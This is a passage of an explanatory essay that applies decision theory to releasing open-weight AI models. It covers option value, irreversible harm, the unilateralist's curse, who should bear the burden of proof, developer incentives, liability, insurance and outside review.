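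The term can cause double counting because investment theorists use "option value" for a related quantity. Fisher argued that the two are equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if one waits from the net value of waiting. In the example, the value of learning is 9.7, and the net value of waiting is 14.7 − 10 = 4.7. The 14.7 already includes the benefit of learning, so adding the 9.7 would count that benefit twice.

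The main objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) discusses this problem for climate policy, where emissions continue while governments wait for better information. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. Greenblatt's argument that open weights help researchers prevent an AI takeover is similar. If waiting carried a 1 percent chance of a permanent loss of 500, its value would fall from 14.7 to 9.7, and publishing now would be slightly better.

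*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models irreversible losses from both publishing and hosting an AI. It compares hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Publishing causes a one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies, but hosting can cause one too, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a government takes control of it.

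Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, hosted access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Hosted access came out best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. Adding a penalty for irreversibility therefore does not settle which option is best, because someone still has to choose its size.

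### Which rule gives which verdict

The table gives each rule's verdict when the chance of danger is 2 percent.

| Case | Expected value, including option value | Least bad worst case | Smallest greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | Wait (14.7 against 10) | Wait | Wait |
| Test catches half of dangerous models | Publish now (10 against 9.85) | Never publish | Never publish |
| Perfect test, but 80% of the harm would happen anyway | Publish now (18 against 14.7) | Wait | Wait |

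People who disagree about the right rule can still agree to wait for a reliable test, unless most of the harm would happen anyway. If the test is unreliable, the rules disagree completely. The difference between 10 and 9.85 is too small to take seriously, but the other two rules would rule out ever publishing even if the chance of danger were far lower.

Decision theory has no single correct rule. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a single best rule are "rare and uninteresting". For a release decision, expected value seems the best starting point because it accounts for how likely the danger is and how much of the harm would happen anyway. A developer should then repeat the calculation across the range of probabilities that informed people find plausible. If the preferred choice changes within that range, the developer's first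 estimate is not a good enough reason to act irreversibly.

### Dangers missing from the list

All these rules need a list of possible outcomes, and an analyst may leave out the one that matters. The usual theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) instead gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to one, so an analyst can give more weight to a strange new danger without giving less to the familiar ones.

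They then multiply the values in each state by its weight. In the example with a perfect test, suppose the safe state has a weight of 1 and the dangerous state a weight of μ. The greatest regret is 480μ for publishing now and 5 for waiting, so the developer should publish now if μ is below about 1 percent, which is almost the same threshold as for the probability. The weight may be a more honest way to express doubt about the list, but nobody knows how to measure it either.

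Dominitz and Manski also add a "residual" state for everything nobody has described. They propose setting limits on how good or bad its outcomes could be, rather than guessing its probability and value. A company that hosts a model has a much better basis for such a limit than one that publishes the weights.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may have similar models, and only one of them has to publish. Suppose that ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

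1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

When several developers can each release an AI on their own, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. The problem arises even if every developer cares only about the common good and is as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic.

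One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

The curse makes a good test less useful. A test might catch 95 percent of dangerous models when one developer uses it. If ten developers use it independently and a single mistake is enough to cause the harm, it catches only about 60 percent. With 14 developers it catches just under half, and in the worked example it would no longer be worth the delay.

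The figure of 40 percent assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they use similar tests and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them errs would be 5 percent, and the true chance is probably between the two. But the more their mistakes overlap, the less reassurance agreement among all ten adds to the opinion of one.

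### Remedies and their critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should be less willing to act alone, and they describe several ways to achieve this. For example, developers could share their evidence before deciding. That may resolve some disagreements, but people with the same evidence may still disagree, and sharing details of a dangerous ability can spread the danger.

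A developer could also correct its estimate by asking what it would believe if it were the most optimistic of the developers facing the same choice. In one version of the model, the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act if the estimated value is above 0. With two decision-makers, each should act only if the estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Few companies could do this calculation for a real release, because they would need to know how many others faced the same choice and how large the errors were.

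The simplest remedy is for the developers to decide as a group, either by deferring to an existing institution or by majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can choose to publish only if it thinks a majority would approve. Biology offers a precedent. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

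It is not obvious who should vote. If only companies with dangerous models can vote, the vote excludes the millions of people who might be harmed and the companies that thought such models too risky to build. Following national law also only partly solves the problem, because the country most optimistic about open weights is the most likely to allow them.

Critics argue that history is full of people who were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. But they also suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better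 than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons.

The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes another criticism, that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational decision-makers could correct for it without communicating. The criticism is fair as a correction to the theory, but the formula still applies to developers that simply trust their own tests.

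Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three. The curse also matters for publishing model weights, because later trials can't undo the release once people have downloaded the model.

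### Who should have to prove what

When nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries have an international obligation to regulate AI, and it applies the precautionary principle. It also cites opposing arguments, including the complaint that SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, would discourage innovation. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes from models more advanced than any known to exist, so requiring proof of harm beforehand would have defeated its purpose.

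The worked example suggests that the confidence needed to count as proof of safety should depend on the stakes. If no further testing is possible, publishing is better than never publishing when 20 − 500d is above zero, where d is the chance that the model is dangerous. The developer therefore needs to be at least 96 percent sure that the model is safe. If a perfect test is available, the developer should be about 99 percent sure before skipping it. If 80 percent of the harm would happen anyway and no test is available, 80 percent confidence is enough. The same standard can therefore require less confidence for an ability that is already widespread than for a new one.

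Making developers produce the evidence is also practical, because they have the weights, training records and computing power, while outsiders often can't test a model until its developer gives them access. Requiring evidence doesn't mean requiring proof of complete safety. Producing it would still be expensive for small companies, which is another reason to exempt less capable models, as Amodei proposes.

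### When the developer gains and others lose

So far the example has counted everyone's gains and losses equally, but a company has reason to care more about its own. Commey describes the company's interest as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm the company takes into account.

Suppose a developer receives the full benefit of 20 but bears only 10 percent of the harm. Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 19 to the developer, so it would not wait even for a perfect test. Waiting would become the better choice only if the developer bore at least 53 percent of the expected harm. A developer may therefore publish too early even if it has estimated every risk correctly.

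This is a good reason not to leave the decision to developers alone. The opposite problem arises when most of the benefits go to other people. If the developer received only 8 of the 20 and had to pay for all the harm, publishing would be worth −2 to the developer and 10 to society. If no further test were possible, a purely self-interested developer would withhold a model it ought to publish.

### Liability and insurance

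Liability would raise χ by making a developer pay for harm it causes. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability has the least effect on the largest disasters. If a company would go bankrupt after losing 50, publishing now is worth 20 − 0.02 × 50 = 19 to its owners, even if the company is legally liable for the full 500.

Open weights make it harder to say who should pay for harm. Tse and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that nobody had settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. They describe a partial answer in the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, under which anyone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes a "provider" with duties of their own. This rule suits a business that fine-tunes a model and sells the result, but a criminal who strips out the safeguards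 is unlikely to register as a provider or compensate the victims.

The same code requires the original provider of an open model with systemic risk to evaluate it, test it against attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties, like those in California's SB 53, may prevent harm, but they do not by themselves establish who pays when harm occurs.

Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem of bankruptcy. At a 2 percent chance of danger, an insurer would have to charge at least 10 to cover a loss of 500. Publishing now would then be worth 10 to a developer that receives all the benefits, and it would prefer to wait for a perfect test. Victims would also be more likely to be paid if the model did cause harm.

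But the insurer has to estimate the same unknown probability. If it believed the chance was 0.5 percent, it might charge only 2.5, and the developer would publish now. A published model could also cause losses to thousands of policyholders at once, but insurers usually rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. An insurer could limit what it pays, but the largest losses would then fall on the victims again. Insurance is therefore better suited to fraud and ordinary break-ins, which are common enough for insurers to price, than to an epidemic.

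### Outside review

An outside reviewer can check a developer's estimate of harm without sharing the developer's interest in releasing the model. Tse and colleagues would require the strictest review, including a third-party audit, for an open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones. A model about equal to the best closed ones would go through standard tests, and one well below them would get a lighter review.

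This scale saves effort on weak models, but it has the same problem as a post-AI baseline, because the standard of comparison shifts as closed models become more dangerous. Review requirements should therefore also depend on the model's absolute capabilities.

Reviewers of open-weight models need access to the weights and internal workings, because attackers will have both. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this uncertainty and allow for it in later decisions.

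Developers have had a good deal of control over outside review, as OpenAI did when outsiders examined its test of gpt-oss. Commey notes that OpenAI supported external testing and the licensing or registration of the most capable models in its 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Anthropic's promise to let federal authorities test its future frontier models gives the government a larger role, but the testing still depends on the company keeping its word.

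The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. If ten reviewers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, and any of them can veto it, they will block about 40 percent of safe models. If a veto requires at least six objections, the chance of wrongly blocking a safe model falls to about three in a million. That improvement disappears if the reviewers all rely on the developer's own test, because they will then all make the same mistake. To judge independently, they need enough time with the weights to build their own tests.
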